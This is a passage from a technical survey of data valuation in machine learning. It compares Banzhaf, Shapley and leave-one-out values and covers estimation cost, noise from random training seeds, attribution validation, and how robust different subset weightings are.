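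### Using every training for Banzhaf values

Every training run can be used to estimate the Banzhaf value of every point. Wang and Jia call their method for doing this the maximum-sample-reuse estimator in *Data Banzhaf*. It includes each training point in a subset with probability 1/2, trains a model on that subset, records the score, and repeats. A point's estimated value is the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average score of those that don't.

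In the three-point example, the four subsets with A have accuracies of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, an average of 13/16. The four without A all have an accuracy of 0.5, or 8/16. The difference, 5/16, is A's Banzhaf value. Grouping the same eight subsets by whether they include B gives B a value of 3/16, and grouping them by whether they include C gives C a value of 1/16.

This works because separate coin flips make each point's presence independent of the others', so the subsets with A and those without it are otherwise alike. If the valuer instead chose the subset size first, giving every size equal weight as the Shapley value does, the subsets with A would tend to be larger, and the comparison would mix A's effect with the effect of having more data. Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing subsets makes this simple comparison work for the Shapley value, or for any semivalue other than Banzhaf.

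Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the two averages gives the same formula as before, but m is now the number of trainings instead of shuffles. The table compares the guarantees for an error of 0.01 on each of 1,000 values, with a failure probability of 0.05.

| Method | Value it estimates | Trainings | Growth with the number of points n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | 212 million | n·log n |
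| Improved group testing | Shapley | 6 million | (log n)² |
| Maximum sample reuse | Banzhaf | 0.2 million | log n |

An error of 0.01 is also too large for typical Banzhaf values. Almost all subsets contain about 500 of the 1,000 points, so under the 1/j limit no value is much above 0.002. But the guarantee again overstates the number of trainings needed. If the scores of random half-size subsets have a standard deviation of 0.01, 400 trainings are enough for a standard error of 0.001.

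Wang and Jia used a set of handwritten digits to test how quickly the rankings settle. They added training runs in batches and compared the ranking before and after each batch. The Banzhaf ranking settled much faster than the Shapley rankings from either permutation sampling or group testing. This is a good reason to choose Banzhaf values when either kind would do, but it does not help someone who needs Shapley values so that payments add up to the total.

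### When most values are nearly equal

Under a very stable algorithm, Shapley values differ so little that a valuer can skip the trainings and divide the total equally. Jia and colleagues prove this for a utility based on the test loss. If the algorithm is uniformly stable, the two scores that the pairwise formula compares differ by at most 2c/k for subsets of size k. Averaging over all sizes gives

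|Shapley(i) − Shapley(j)| ≤ 2c·(1 + ln(n − 1)) / (n − 1)

The limit shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. With c = 1 and 1,000 points, it is about 0.016, which is small compared with the whole score but large compared with an average value of 0.001. So the theorem justifies equal division for someone who can tolerate a fixed absolute error, but it doesn't show that the contributors deserve nearly equal payments.

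Jia and colleagues tested the idea with ridge regression on a diabetes dataset. Stronger regularisation makes the algorithm more stable, and at first it brought the values closer together. When the regularisation became so strong that the model no longer fitted the data, the values spread out again.

A related method assumes that most values are close to the average and only a few stand out. Jia and colleagues saw this pattern in 1,000 handwritten digits. Their method, compressive permutation sampling, shuffles the data as usual but averages a limited number of sums, in which each point's credit has a random plus or minus sign, rather than averaging each point's credits separately. It then finds the values that fit these sums and differ least in total from the average value. On the digits, it needed far fewer shuffles for the same error, though the advantage shrank as the number of shuffles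 grew. The proof assumes that more data never lowers the score, and the error has a floor that depends on how many values actually stand out.

### How values shrink as the data grow

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) work out how large an error is acceptable in an estimate. They consider a single data source whose records stay fixed while more sources are added, each drawn independently from the same population. The score is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data.

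Once k typical sources have pooled their data, that average hardly varies from one group to another. A new source moves it only slightly, in proportion to its share of the records. Let r(i) be the number of records from source i, r̄ the average number per source, and c(i) the sensitivity of the score to the difference between source i and the population. The marginal contribution is then about c(i)·r(i)/(k·r̄), and averaging over all sizes gives, for n sources,

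Shapley(i) ≈ c(i) · r(i)/r̄ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / n

The sum in brackets is close to ln n, so the value shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n. Jia and colleagues' bound on the difference between two values shrinks at the same rate, which confirms that equal division can have a tiny absolute error but a large percentage error.

An estimate is useful only if its error shrinks faster than the value. Permutation sampling meets this condition if the number of shuffles grows faster than (n/ln n)². Going from 1,000 to 10,000 sources multiplies this quantity by about 56, and each shuffle also takes ten times as many trainings. This requirement is based on a worst case. In a synthetic experiment with up to 3,500 sources, permutation sampling approached the formula faster than predicted, because most subsets in a shuffle are large and the source's contributions to them vary little.

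Tamine and colleagues propose the formula as a benchmark for estimators when there are too many sources to compute exact values. The benchmark would be rough, because its relative error shrinks only like 1/ln n, so going from 1,000 sources to a million halves the error. They acknowledge that the smoothness assumption excludes many utilities that come from complex training procedures. Their experiment used a simple mathematical function as the score and trained no models, so it is unclear how well the formula describes real models.

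### Confidence intervals

A valuer can report the uncertainty of an estimate without Hoeffding's worst-case bound. The standard deviation of a point's credits across the shuffles gives an estimate of σ. If m is large, the interval within 1.96σ/√m of the estimated value contains the true value about 95% of the time.

This interval covers only the error from using a limited number of shuffles. A point's exact value would also change if the rest of the dataset were a different sample from the same population. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) therefore treats the Shapley value as a random quantity and defines a "distributional" version, the point's expected Shapley value over all datasets of a given size that contain it.

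Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference*, derive confidence intervals for this second kind of uncertainty. They use the theory of U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all groups of a given size in a sample. The average marginal contribution Δ(i, s) is a U-statistic because it averages over all subsets of s other points. The Shapley value combines n such averages, and Wu, Liu and colleagues call the statistics "infinite-order" because the largest groups grow with the dataset. Kwon and Zou had earlier worked out how Δ(i, s) varies when the subset size grows in this way, but for one size at a time.

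The theory describes what happens as the dataset becomes large and assumes that the points are random draws from a population. Data from a hospital whose patients all come from one region may not satisfy this assumption. The intervals help a data buyer judge whether a type of record will still be valuable next year, but someone dividing a fixed payment for an existing dataset needs only the interval for the shuffles.

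*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) separates error due to random data from error due to using a limited number of shuffles, in a setting where each participant supplies random samples from a distribution. For example, suppose a participant's value is estimated on each of several randomly drawn datasets, and the estimates have a variance of 5. If the limited number of shuffles accounts for 2 of that, the other 3 comes from the data, and using more shuffles can't reduce it.

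### Learning to predict scores and values

Another way to reduce the number of trainings is to predict the scores of some subsets without training on them. *DUPRE* (2025) does this with a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It learns from subsets with known scores and assumes that subsets containing similar data have similar scores. The valuer can then use the predictions to calculate Shapley values and a range for each. In a test with handwritten digits divided among five owners, all the actual values fell within the predicted ranges, but five values are too few to show how reliable the ranges are. No test had more than 20 owners, so the evidence is about valuing whole sources of data, not thousands of single examples.

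In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a neural network, the "explainer", to output Shapley values directly. It takes a test image and a label, and returns each training example's Shapley value for that prediction. A subset's utility is the probability that a model trained on it gives to the label.

The explainer can learn without ever seeing a true Shapley value, because Shapley values are also the solution of a least-squares problem. Among all sets of n numbers that add up to the full dataset's score minus the empty set's, they are the ones that best predict the scores of subsets by simple addition. The fit minimises the weighted average of

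[U(S) − U(empty set) − the sum of the values of the points in S]²

In this average, the subsets of size s have a total weight proportional to 1/[s(n − s)], as in group testing. Training the explainer involves drawing subsets with these weights, training a model on each, and adjusting the explainer to reduce the squared error.

With 100 training images of handwritten digits, the whole process took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for Ghorbani and Zou's method. A variant that trains each subset's model for only ten passes over the data took 590 seconds. Another variant took 183 seconds by treating all the images with the same label as one player and giving them nearly equal values. After the initial process, valuing the training data for a new test image takes a single run of the explainer. Someone who kept the models from permutation sampling could also run them on the new image without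 retraining, but would have to store thousands of them.

The evidence for the explainer's accuracy is weak. Sun and colleagues tested it by removing the training images with the highest values and measuring how much worse the model predicted the test image, but they did not compare its output with exact Shapley values. Removing the top tenth of the digit images raised the loss to 4.0 when they were ranked by the explainer's values and to 0.5 when they were ranked by values from Ghorbani and Zou's older method. However, the older method's values measured each image's contribution to accuracy on the whole test set, not to the prediction for that test image.

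A method can also do well on this test just by identifying the right label. The ten digits were equally common, so removing a tenth of the images can remove every example of the right digit, and a model trained without sevens cannot recognise them. The variant with nearly equal values within each label did even better at this point, with a loss of 5.2, although it barely distinguishes between images of the same digit. Doing well on the test is therefore weak evidence that a method can divide a payment among the people who supplied the sevens.

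## How random training makes the values noisy

Training a model on every subset would eliminate sampling error, but the values could still differ on a second attempt because many learning algorithms make random choices. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees the training examples in a random order. Training may also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds therefore produce different models, usually with different scores.

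The three-point example has no such noise, because the data fully determine a nearest-neighbour model. For a neural network, V(A(S)) is random, and so is a data value calculated from one run per subset.

### How many seeds a leave-one-out value takes

Let U(S) now stand for the average score over all possible seeds. The score of a single run is then

score(S, seed) = U(S) + noise

The noise is zero on average and has a standard deviation s, which we can take to be the same with and without the example being valued. Averaging R runs with different seeds reduces it to s/√R. A LOO value is the difference between two such averages, one for the full dataset and one for the dataset without example i. If all the seeds are independent, the variances add up to 2s²/R, so

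standard error of LOO(i) = s·√(2/R)

Suppose a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points (30 images), and one training example raises the average accuracy by 0.01 points (one image). With one training run that includes the example and one that leaves it out, the estimated LOO value has a standard error of 0.42 points and the right sign only about 51% of the time. With R seeds on each side, the standard error is 0.3 × √(2/R), so reducing it to half the true effect takes 7,200 seeds on each side. The estimate then exceeds two standard errors only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 14,500 seeds on each side.

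The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own 7,200 runs without it. For 1,000 examples, that is 7.2 million runs, or nearly 14 years at a minute each. A deterministic algorithm would need 1,001 runs, one on the full dataset and one without each example.

The effect of one example tends to shrink as the dataset grows, so larger datasets tend to need more seeds. The number of seeds needed per example is proportional to (s/effect)², where s is the noise. If the effect shrinks in inverse proportion to the dataset's size while the noise stays the same, a dataset ten times larger needs a hundred times as many seeds per example.

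### Rankings that change with the seed

Wang and Jia measured this instability in *Data Banzhaf*. They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, and used its accuracy on held-out images as the utility. They calculated LOO and Shapley values five times, changing only the randomness of the training, and plotted the results for 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for LOO and 0.038 for Shapley. With both methods, the values of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the others.

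They also counted how many of the highest-ranked images stayed at the top in every run. Fewer than 10% did, whether "the top" meant the first few per cent or the whole upper half, and the lowest-ranked images were just as unstable. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 6% of the upper half would stay there in every run, so these rankings were close to random. The gap between 0.001 and 0.038 is weak evidence that Shapley values are more stable than LOO values, because with 20 images and five runs, the average correlation between unrelated rankings varies by about 0.07 by chance.

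Ordinary noise is enough to explain correlations this low. If the true LOO values have a standard deviation of v across the examples, and each valuation trains once without each example, two valuations have an expected correlation of about

1 / (1 + s²/v²)

With s = 0.3 and v = 0.01, this is 1/901, or about 0.001. The full dataset's score is noisy too, but that noise shifts every LOO value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. Someone who saw only one such valuation of 1,000 examples would find the ranking convincing, and the top example would appear to be worth about a percentage point.

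Wang and Jia look for subset weights that make the ranking less sensitive to noise. Another remedy is to define the utility as the expected score, but they argue that estimating it accurately requires training several times on the same subset, which adds a lot of computation, and that the estimate is very noisy with only one or a few runs.

The cost is unavoidable for LOO, which has only two subsets to work with. A Shapley estimate, however, is an average over many subsets, and the noise can cancel across them without an accurate score for any one subset. Suppose a point's credits in permutation sampling have a standard deviation of σ because the subsets differ. Training noise adds 2s² to the variance of each credit. If every training uses a new seed, the variance of the average after m shuffles is

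(σ² + 2s²) / m

Repeating each training R times would reduce 2s² to 2s²/R, but the same budget would then cover only m/R shuffles, so the variance would be (Rσ² + 2s²)/m. This is never smaller than the variance without repeats, so the valuer should use extra trainings for new shuffles rather than repeats.

With 1,000 points, an s of 0.003 (the same 0.3 percentage points) and a target standard error of 0.0001, the noise term alone still requires 1,800 shuffles, or 1.8 million training runs. Noisier scores in small subsets would raise this number.

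### What an average over seeds measures

Averaging over seeds estimates the expected LOO value:

expected LOO(i) = average score with i − average score without i

Both averages are over every seed the algorithm might use. K and Søgaard recommended such averages in 2021 to stabilise estimates of an example's influence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues call the same quantity "mean influence" in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025).

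The expected value describes the learning algorithm, not any one trained model. If an example raises accuracy by one point in half of all runs and lowers it by one point in the other half, its expected LOO value is zero, but it still affected whichever model the company released. An engineer investigating a mistake that model made needs to know the example's effect on that particular model. For payments, the expected value seems fairer, because a contributor's share then doesn't depend on a seed that happened to suit someone else's data.

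Removing an example can also change how much the runs differ from one another, which an average doesn't show. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose comparing the whole distribution of results with and without the example. In a small regression problem, they found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, an effect that a ranking by mean influence would miss.

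They then removed random tenths of the training data from two tasks, predicting the strength of concrete and recognising handwritten digits, and trained 50 models on each of the 20 reduced datasets. They ranked the removals by their effect on the average output and again by their effect on the output's variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for concrete and 11% for digits, close to the 10% expected of unrelated rankings. A data value based only on the average score therefore leaves out how much the data make training more consistent, which a hospital that retrains its model every month might well pay for.

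### Whether there is a signal to find

Training with more random seeds can help only if single examples have a consistent effect. Earlier studies found that attribution methods, which predict an example's effect without retraining, were poor at predicting the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", and explain the mismatch by this noise rather than by a failure of the methods.

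They tested this with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They predicted how removing each of several training examples would change the network's output for one fixed query. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of giving an example less weight through every step of training. They then removed each example in turn and retrained the network with many random seeds.

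Comparing individual runs gave a correlation close to zero, because the outputs varied widely between seeds and looked almost the same whichever example was missing. But as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, the correlation between predicted and actual average outputs approached 90%. The seeds for the full and reduced datasets were independent, so the agreement didn't rely on matching the runs.

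So single examples do have consistent effects, at least in this case, and a method can predict them well even when any one retraining appears to contradict its predictions. But the network and dataset were small, and the outcome was a continuous output for one query. Accuracy over a whole test set is harder to work with because it changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong.

### Using the same seeds with and without an example

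Some of the noise may be common to both sides of the comparison. A lucky set of starting weights, for example, can raise the score whether or not the example is in the training data. If the valuer uses the same seeds on both sides, that part of the noise cancels. With c for the correlation between the noise in two runs that share a seed, the standard error becomes

s·√(2(1 − c)/R)

In the example with 7,200 seeds per side, sharing seeds reduces the number to 720 if c is 0.9 and to 72 if c is 0.99. If c is zero, sharing seeds doesn't reduce it.

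Using the same seed often isn't enough to make c high. A program that shuffles n examples will usually put n − 1 examples in a completely different order, even with the same seed. The two runs then start from the same weights but train on different data at every step. Even if the order stays the same, the missing example slightly alters one update, and later updates can magnify the difference until the models are no more alike than two trained with different seeds. Some GPU operations also give slightly different results each time.

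Where the pairing fails, using a single fixed seed makes the values reproducible but not accurate, because the valuer gets the same noise every time. A valuer acting in bad faith could also search for a seed that gives the values they want, since no seed is more defensible than another.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) paired their training runs with unusual care. They tested whether two attribution methods, their own LoRIF and the earlier LoGRA, could predict LOO effects in GPT-2, a small language model. The training data were 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and they picked 50 of these at random before calculating any attributions. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs (50 × 51).

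Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order. GPT-2 processed the passages in batches of eight. When a passage was missing, its batch had seven, so the later batches didn't change. Li and colleagues also turned off dropout and made the GPU calculations deterministic.

They measured how much each removal changed the model's loss on 487 other passages, averaged the change over the 50 seeds, and compared the average with the predictions. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of test passages, not for the choice of the 50 removals or the noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds.

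That remaining noise makes it hard to judge a correlation of 0.4. The methods may be mediocre, or the measured effects may still be too noisy for any method to match. One way to find out would be to split the seeds into two groups of 25 and correlate the effects measured in each. If that correlation were 0.5, for instance, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.82 with the 50-seed averages.

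The 2,550 runs covered only 50 of the 1,024 passages. Testing all 1,024 the same way would take 51,250 runs, and this dataset is tiny by the standards of language models.

### Correcting for the noise

Researchers usually test attribution methods on much larger removals. They draw random subsets, often half the training data each, retrain on every subset, and check how well a method predicts which subsets give better results for a query. The rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over many queries, is called the linear datamodeling score. Noise lowers this score even if the method is perfect, so researchers train several models on each subset, commonly five, and average the results.

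Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much the score falls and how to correct it. They compare two variances: that of the results when the seed changes but the subset stays the same, and that of the average results when the subset changes. The first divided by the second is the noise-to-signal ratio. With R seeds per subset,

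measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ratio/R)

The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the results. But it adds ratio/R to the variance of the results, relative to the signal, and this lowers the correlation, which is divided by the square root of that variance. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predictions and results are jointly normal, and the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 in all 220 settings they checked.

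They estimated the ratio for three tasks, training 20 or 40 models on each of 300 or 400 random halves of the data. The table gives the median ratio over all queries and the correlation that the formula implies for a perfect attribution method.

| Task | Noise-to-signal ratio | Perfect method, one seed | Perfect method, five seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photos | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
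| Judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, the seed matters more than which half of the photos the network trains on. One likely reason is that this network started from random weights each time, while the other two tasks used pretrained language models, whose starting weights are largely the same in every run.

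On WikiText-2, all the subsets shared the same seeds. Part of each seed's effect was therefore the same for every subset and could not change their order, so Vary and colleagues removed it before estimating the noise. Paired seeds cancel the shared effect in a LOO comparison in the same way.

The correction needs at least two runs per subset because it estimates the noise variance from the spread between runs on the same subset. Vary and colleagues average this estimate over all subsets, divide it by R, the number of runs per subset, and subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages. They then recalculate the correlation with the smaller variance. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise 3.43, as on CIFAR-10, and there are two runs per subset. The subset averages then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a method with a true correlation of 0.5 appears to have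 one of 0.30. Subtracting 3.43/2 brings the variance back to 1 and the correlation back to 0.5. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction in 1904.

The correction reduces the number of trainings needed because the noise no longer has to be averaged away. Without it, reducing the bias means training on every subset with more seeds, which leaves fewer subsets for the same number of trainings. Even with the best balance between seeds and subsets, the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of trainings, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so the same cut takes a hundred times as many.

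In the experiments, two seeds per subset estimated the score as accurately as the usual five, with between half and a fifth as many training runs. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds was much less biased than a plain average over 20 seeds.

However, this corrects only the overall correlation. It doesn't reveal which subsets had lucky runs, so it can't repair an individual score or data value. A valuer can still use the same reasoning to find out how reliable a set of values is. If two valuations with different seeds have a correlation of r, the average of R valuations has a correlation with the expected values of about

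√(R·r / (1 + (R − 1)·r))

Taken at face value, Wang and Jia's figure of 0.038 for Shapley means that the values from one valuation have a correlation of only 0.19 with the expected values, and that raising the correlation to 0.9 would require averaging about 108 complete valuations. For LOO, where their figure is 0.001, it would require more than 4,000.

### Why removing many examples is easier to measure

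Retraining is about equally noisy whether one example is missing or a thousand are, so larger effects take fewer seeds to measure. If k examples each change the score by the same amount in the same direction, removing them all has k times the effect of removing one and takes 1/k² as many seeds to measure. Ten such examples would need 72 seeds in the case where one example needed 7,200.

The signal from a random half of the data is much larger than the signal from one example, even though helpful and harmful examples partly cancel. Suppose the examples' effects add up and have a standard deviation of v across n examples. The scores of random halves then have a standard deviation of about v·√n/2, so the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is about n/4 times as large for single removals as for random halves.

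For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photos, this raises the ratio from 3.43 to about 43,000. The ratio becomes about 2,400 for QNLI, also with 50,000 examples, and about 450 for WikiText-2, with 4,656. The number of independent seeds per side needed to detect a typical example's effect on one query at two standard errors is eight times the ratio, or about 340,000 for CIFAR-10 and 3,600 for WikiText-2. These figures are rough because real effects don't simply add up, and a few examples may matter far more than the rest for any given query. But they show why five seeds can be enough to test attribution methods on random halves and still be far too few to measure LOO values.

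Li and colleagues also tested large removals, using all 232,585 passages of their Wikipedia collection and only three paired seeds. For each of ten queries, they removed either the passages LoRIF ranked as most helpful or those it ranked lowest, and retrained GPT-2. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well.

| Passages removed | Change after removing the highest-ranked | Change after removing the lowest-ranked |
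| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing more passages also meant training for fewer steps, because the number of passes over the data stayed the same. This accounts for some of the change in the larger removals. Predictions still improved when the lowest-ranked passages were removed.

Comparing two similar groups was still difficult. Removing LoGRA's top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.90 and removing LoRIF's raised it by 0.87, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

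A group's total effect also doesn't determine each member's value. The increase in perplexity per passage fell from about 0.007 for the top 128 passages to 0.0002 for the top quarter, so dividing the total equally would badly undervalue the most useful passages.

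## Choosing subset weights that withstand noise

Training with more seeds makes each score more accurate. A valuer can also accept noisy scores and choose a semivalue whose weights let less of the noise through. Suppose each subset gets one training run, and the noise in the scores is independent with a standard deviation of s. A point's value uses each subset's score at most once, so the variance of the noise in that value is

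2s² × the sum, over all sizes k, of q(k)² / (number of subsets of size k without the point)

where q(k) is the semivalue's weight on size k. With ten points, the noise in a value has a standard deviation of 1.41s for LOO, 0.22s for Shapley and 0.06s for Banzhaf. LOO depends on only two scores. The Shapley value uses all 1,024, but it gives a tenth of its weight to a single subset of nine points and another tenth to the empty set. These two marginal contributions produce 86% of its noise variance. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so more of the noise cancels.

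### The safety margin

Reducing noise does not help if the values of different points also move closer together. Wang and Jia therefore compare the noise with the gap between two points, i and j. For each subset T that contains neither point, the gap is U(T with i) − U(T with j). The noiseless utility separates the points by t if, for every size of T from 0 to n − 2, the average gap over subsets of that size is at least t.

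The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance to the utilities that can tie such a pair or reverse its order. Wang and Jia measure this size by squaring the change in each of the 2ⁿ utilities, adding the squares and taking the square root.

| Semivalue | Safety margin | With ten points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOO | t | t |
| Shapley | less than t(n − 1) | 5.8t |
| Banzhaf | t·2^(n/2 − 1) | 16t |

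They prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. The difference between two points' values is a weighted sum of the gaps, with a weight f(T) for each subset T. If the average gap is t at every size, this sum is t times the total of the weights. The most efficient way to cancel it is to change each score in proportion to its weight, which gives

safety margin = t × (sum of f) / √(sum of f²)

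For LOO, only one T has any weight, the one with all the other points, so the fraction is 1. For Banzhaf with ten points, 2⁸ = 256 subsets have equal weights, so it is 256/√256 = 16. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is largest when all the weights f(T) are equal. (Some semivalues that treat odd and even subset sizes differently also achieve this, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them.)

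All these margins are too large by a factor of √2, because the proof counts only one of the two scores in each gap. Lowering one score by t/2 and raising the other by t/2 is enough to tie two LOO values that differ by t, and that is a disturbance of only t/√2. The comparison between methods stays the same.

### What the guarantee assumes

The disturbance is measured over all 2ⁿ scores together, so it grows quickly with the dataset. Independent noise of size s in every score adds up to a disturbance of about s·2^(n/2). The Banzhaf margin, half of t·2^(n/2), grows at the same rate, so it exceeds the disturbance only if s is less than about t/2 (closer to t/3 with the √2 correction), however many points there are. In the earlier example, one image changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and the noise was 0.3 points, far too much for the guarantee to apply.

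Random noise is also much less harmful than the worst case. If the noise is independent and the valuer trains on every subset, the corrected margin divided by s is the number of standard errors between the two values. With ten points and s equal to t, this number is 0.7 for LOO, 4.1 for Shapley and 11.3 for Banzhaf. Shapley would almost always rank the pair correctly, so Banzhaf's larger margin would make little practical difference.

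Wang and Jia assumed worst-case noise partly because the real noise is hard to describe. Even for a one-variable regression trained by gradient descent from a random start, the density of the validation error has no tractable formula. Hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate attacks can also make scores wrong. But Wang and Jia list the worst-case assumption as a limitation.

Requiring a gap at every subset size is also demanding. In the three-point example, A has a higher value than B under LOO, Shapley and Banzhaf, but a model trained on either point alone has an accuracy of 0.5. The gap is therefore zero when T is empty, and the guarantee doesn't apply to this pair. In Kwon and Zou's datasets, the gap between correctly labelled and mislabelled points also vanished in large subsets.

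### Banzhaf values on 13 datasets

Banzhaf rankings can be far more stable in practice than the theory guarantees. In the CIFAR-10 test where Wang and Jia's Shapley rankings were close to random, Banzhaf rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.856 between runs.

They also tried the values on two tasks, using neural networks. In the first, they rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and used each one as the probability of selecting that point during training. In the second, they flipped a tenth of the labels and flagged the tenth of points with the lowest values. Since this flags as many points as there are wrong labels, F1 equals the share of wrong labels found, and random flagging would score about 0.1.

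| Dataset | Accuracy after reweighting, Banzhaf | Accuracy after reweighting, Shapley | Wrong labels (F1), Banzhaf | Wrong labels (F1), Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| FMNIST | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Click | 0.600 | 0.589 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Fraud | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Creditcard | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
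| Vehicle | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Apsfail | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Phoneme | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wind | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Pol | 0.856 | 0.836 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CPU | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Among the seven valuation methods compared, Banzhaf was best or tied for best at reweighting on 11 datasets. Its gains were small, at most 2.4 percentage points over Shapley and 3.3 over training without weights.

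The results for wrong labels are more mixed. Banzhaf found more of them than Shapley on eight datasets, but the margin was usually larger where Shapley found more. Averaged over all 13 datasets, F1 is 0.33 for Banzhaf and 0.35 for Shapley. Wang and Jia say that Banzhaf performed best overall, which is true by number of first places (six of 13) but not by average F1. Semmler and de Benito Delgado found a similar split in their replication of CS-Shapley, with Banzhaf better at finding highly influential points and CS-Shapley useful for finding corrupted labels.

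### What equal weights do to copies and outliers

The Banzhaf value is more stable than the Shapley value, but it undervalues near-copies. Bai and Zhi showed that when a model needs only one of m interchangeable points, the Shapley value splits the credit evenly among them. But if the group adds u to the score, *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* proves that each point's Banzhaf value is only u/2^(m − 1), because most random subsets already contain another copy. With ten copies, each gets u/512, or about 2% of u in total. Someone who discarded the lowest-valued points could therefore lose the whole group, much as with LOO.

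The same weights protect against irrelevant data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) adds random points to a corner of a two-dimensional dataset, far from the test points. The added points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the original points' Banzhaf values didn't change, but the original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. In a data market that paid by Shapley value, a seller could add irrelevant points to collect money that would otherwise go to other sellers.

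The difference comes from small subsets. With five voting neighbours and 100 training points, the farthest point gets a vote only when fewer than five others come before it, which happens in one of every 20 arrival orders. If each of the other points is instead included with probability one half, the subset almost never contains fewer than five.

### Matching the weights to the noise

In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu include each of the other points in a subset with probability w, instead of always using one half. Setting w = 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, and w = 1 gives the leave-one-out value. A smaller w favours smaller subsets. Li and Yu also show that Wang and Jia's method of reusing every training run to estimate every point's value works for any w between 0 and 1. Wang and Jia had described the method as unique to the Banzhaf value.

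They also replace the worst-case disturbance with a simple noise model. Each training point contributes a random factor to the noise, one when it is in the subset and another when it is absent, and the noise in a score is the product of these factors. If the factors have variances a (absent) and b (present) and covariance c, and c is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

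w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Equal variances give w = 0.5. If scores are noisier when points are absent, with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the formula gives w = 0.75, which puts more weight on larger subsets. "Most robust" here means the noise can scatter the values least. The criterion doesn't measure how well the values distinguish good points from bad ones.

Li and Yu fitted this model to real training noise using only ten training points from each of two datasets. Both fits gave a w of about 0.53, and the resulting values were the most consistent of those tested. For larger datasets, they tried 21 settings of w. Across the 20 datasets they reported, most with 1,000 training points, the w that gave the most consistent values ranged from 0 to 0.85. Ordinary Banzhaf was the most consistent on only one dataset.

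Even so, the average rank correlation between runs with different seeds was 0.56 to 0.97 for ordinary Banzhaf, compared with 0.33 or less for Shapley. Part of this gap probably comes from the estimation methods. Each valuation used 400,000 trainings, all of which helped to estimate every Banzhaf value. For Shapley with 1,000 points, the same number of trainings yields only about 400 marginal contributions per point.

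A consistent ranking can still be poor at finding wrong labels. On the 2dplanes data, w = 0.80 gave the most consistent ranking, but w = 0.05 was best at finding wrong labels, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.35 for ordinary Banzhaf. The lower setting was also best at this on 12 other datasets. With 1,000 points, it uses subsets of about 50. But Li and Yu picked the best w after seeing the results, so the gain would probably be smaller for someone who has to choose w in advance.

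### Putting the weight on small subsets

Banzhaf scores well on the safety margin because it mostly uses the subset sizes with the most subsets. But subsets that are never sampled don't help someone who can run only a few thousand trainings. The size of a point's effect relative to the noise in each sampled contribution then matters more than the number of subsets.

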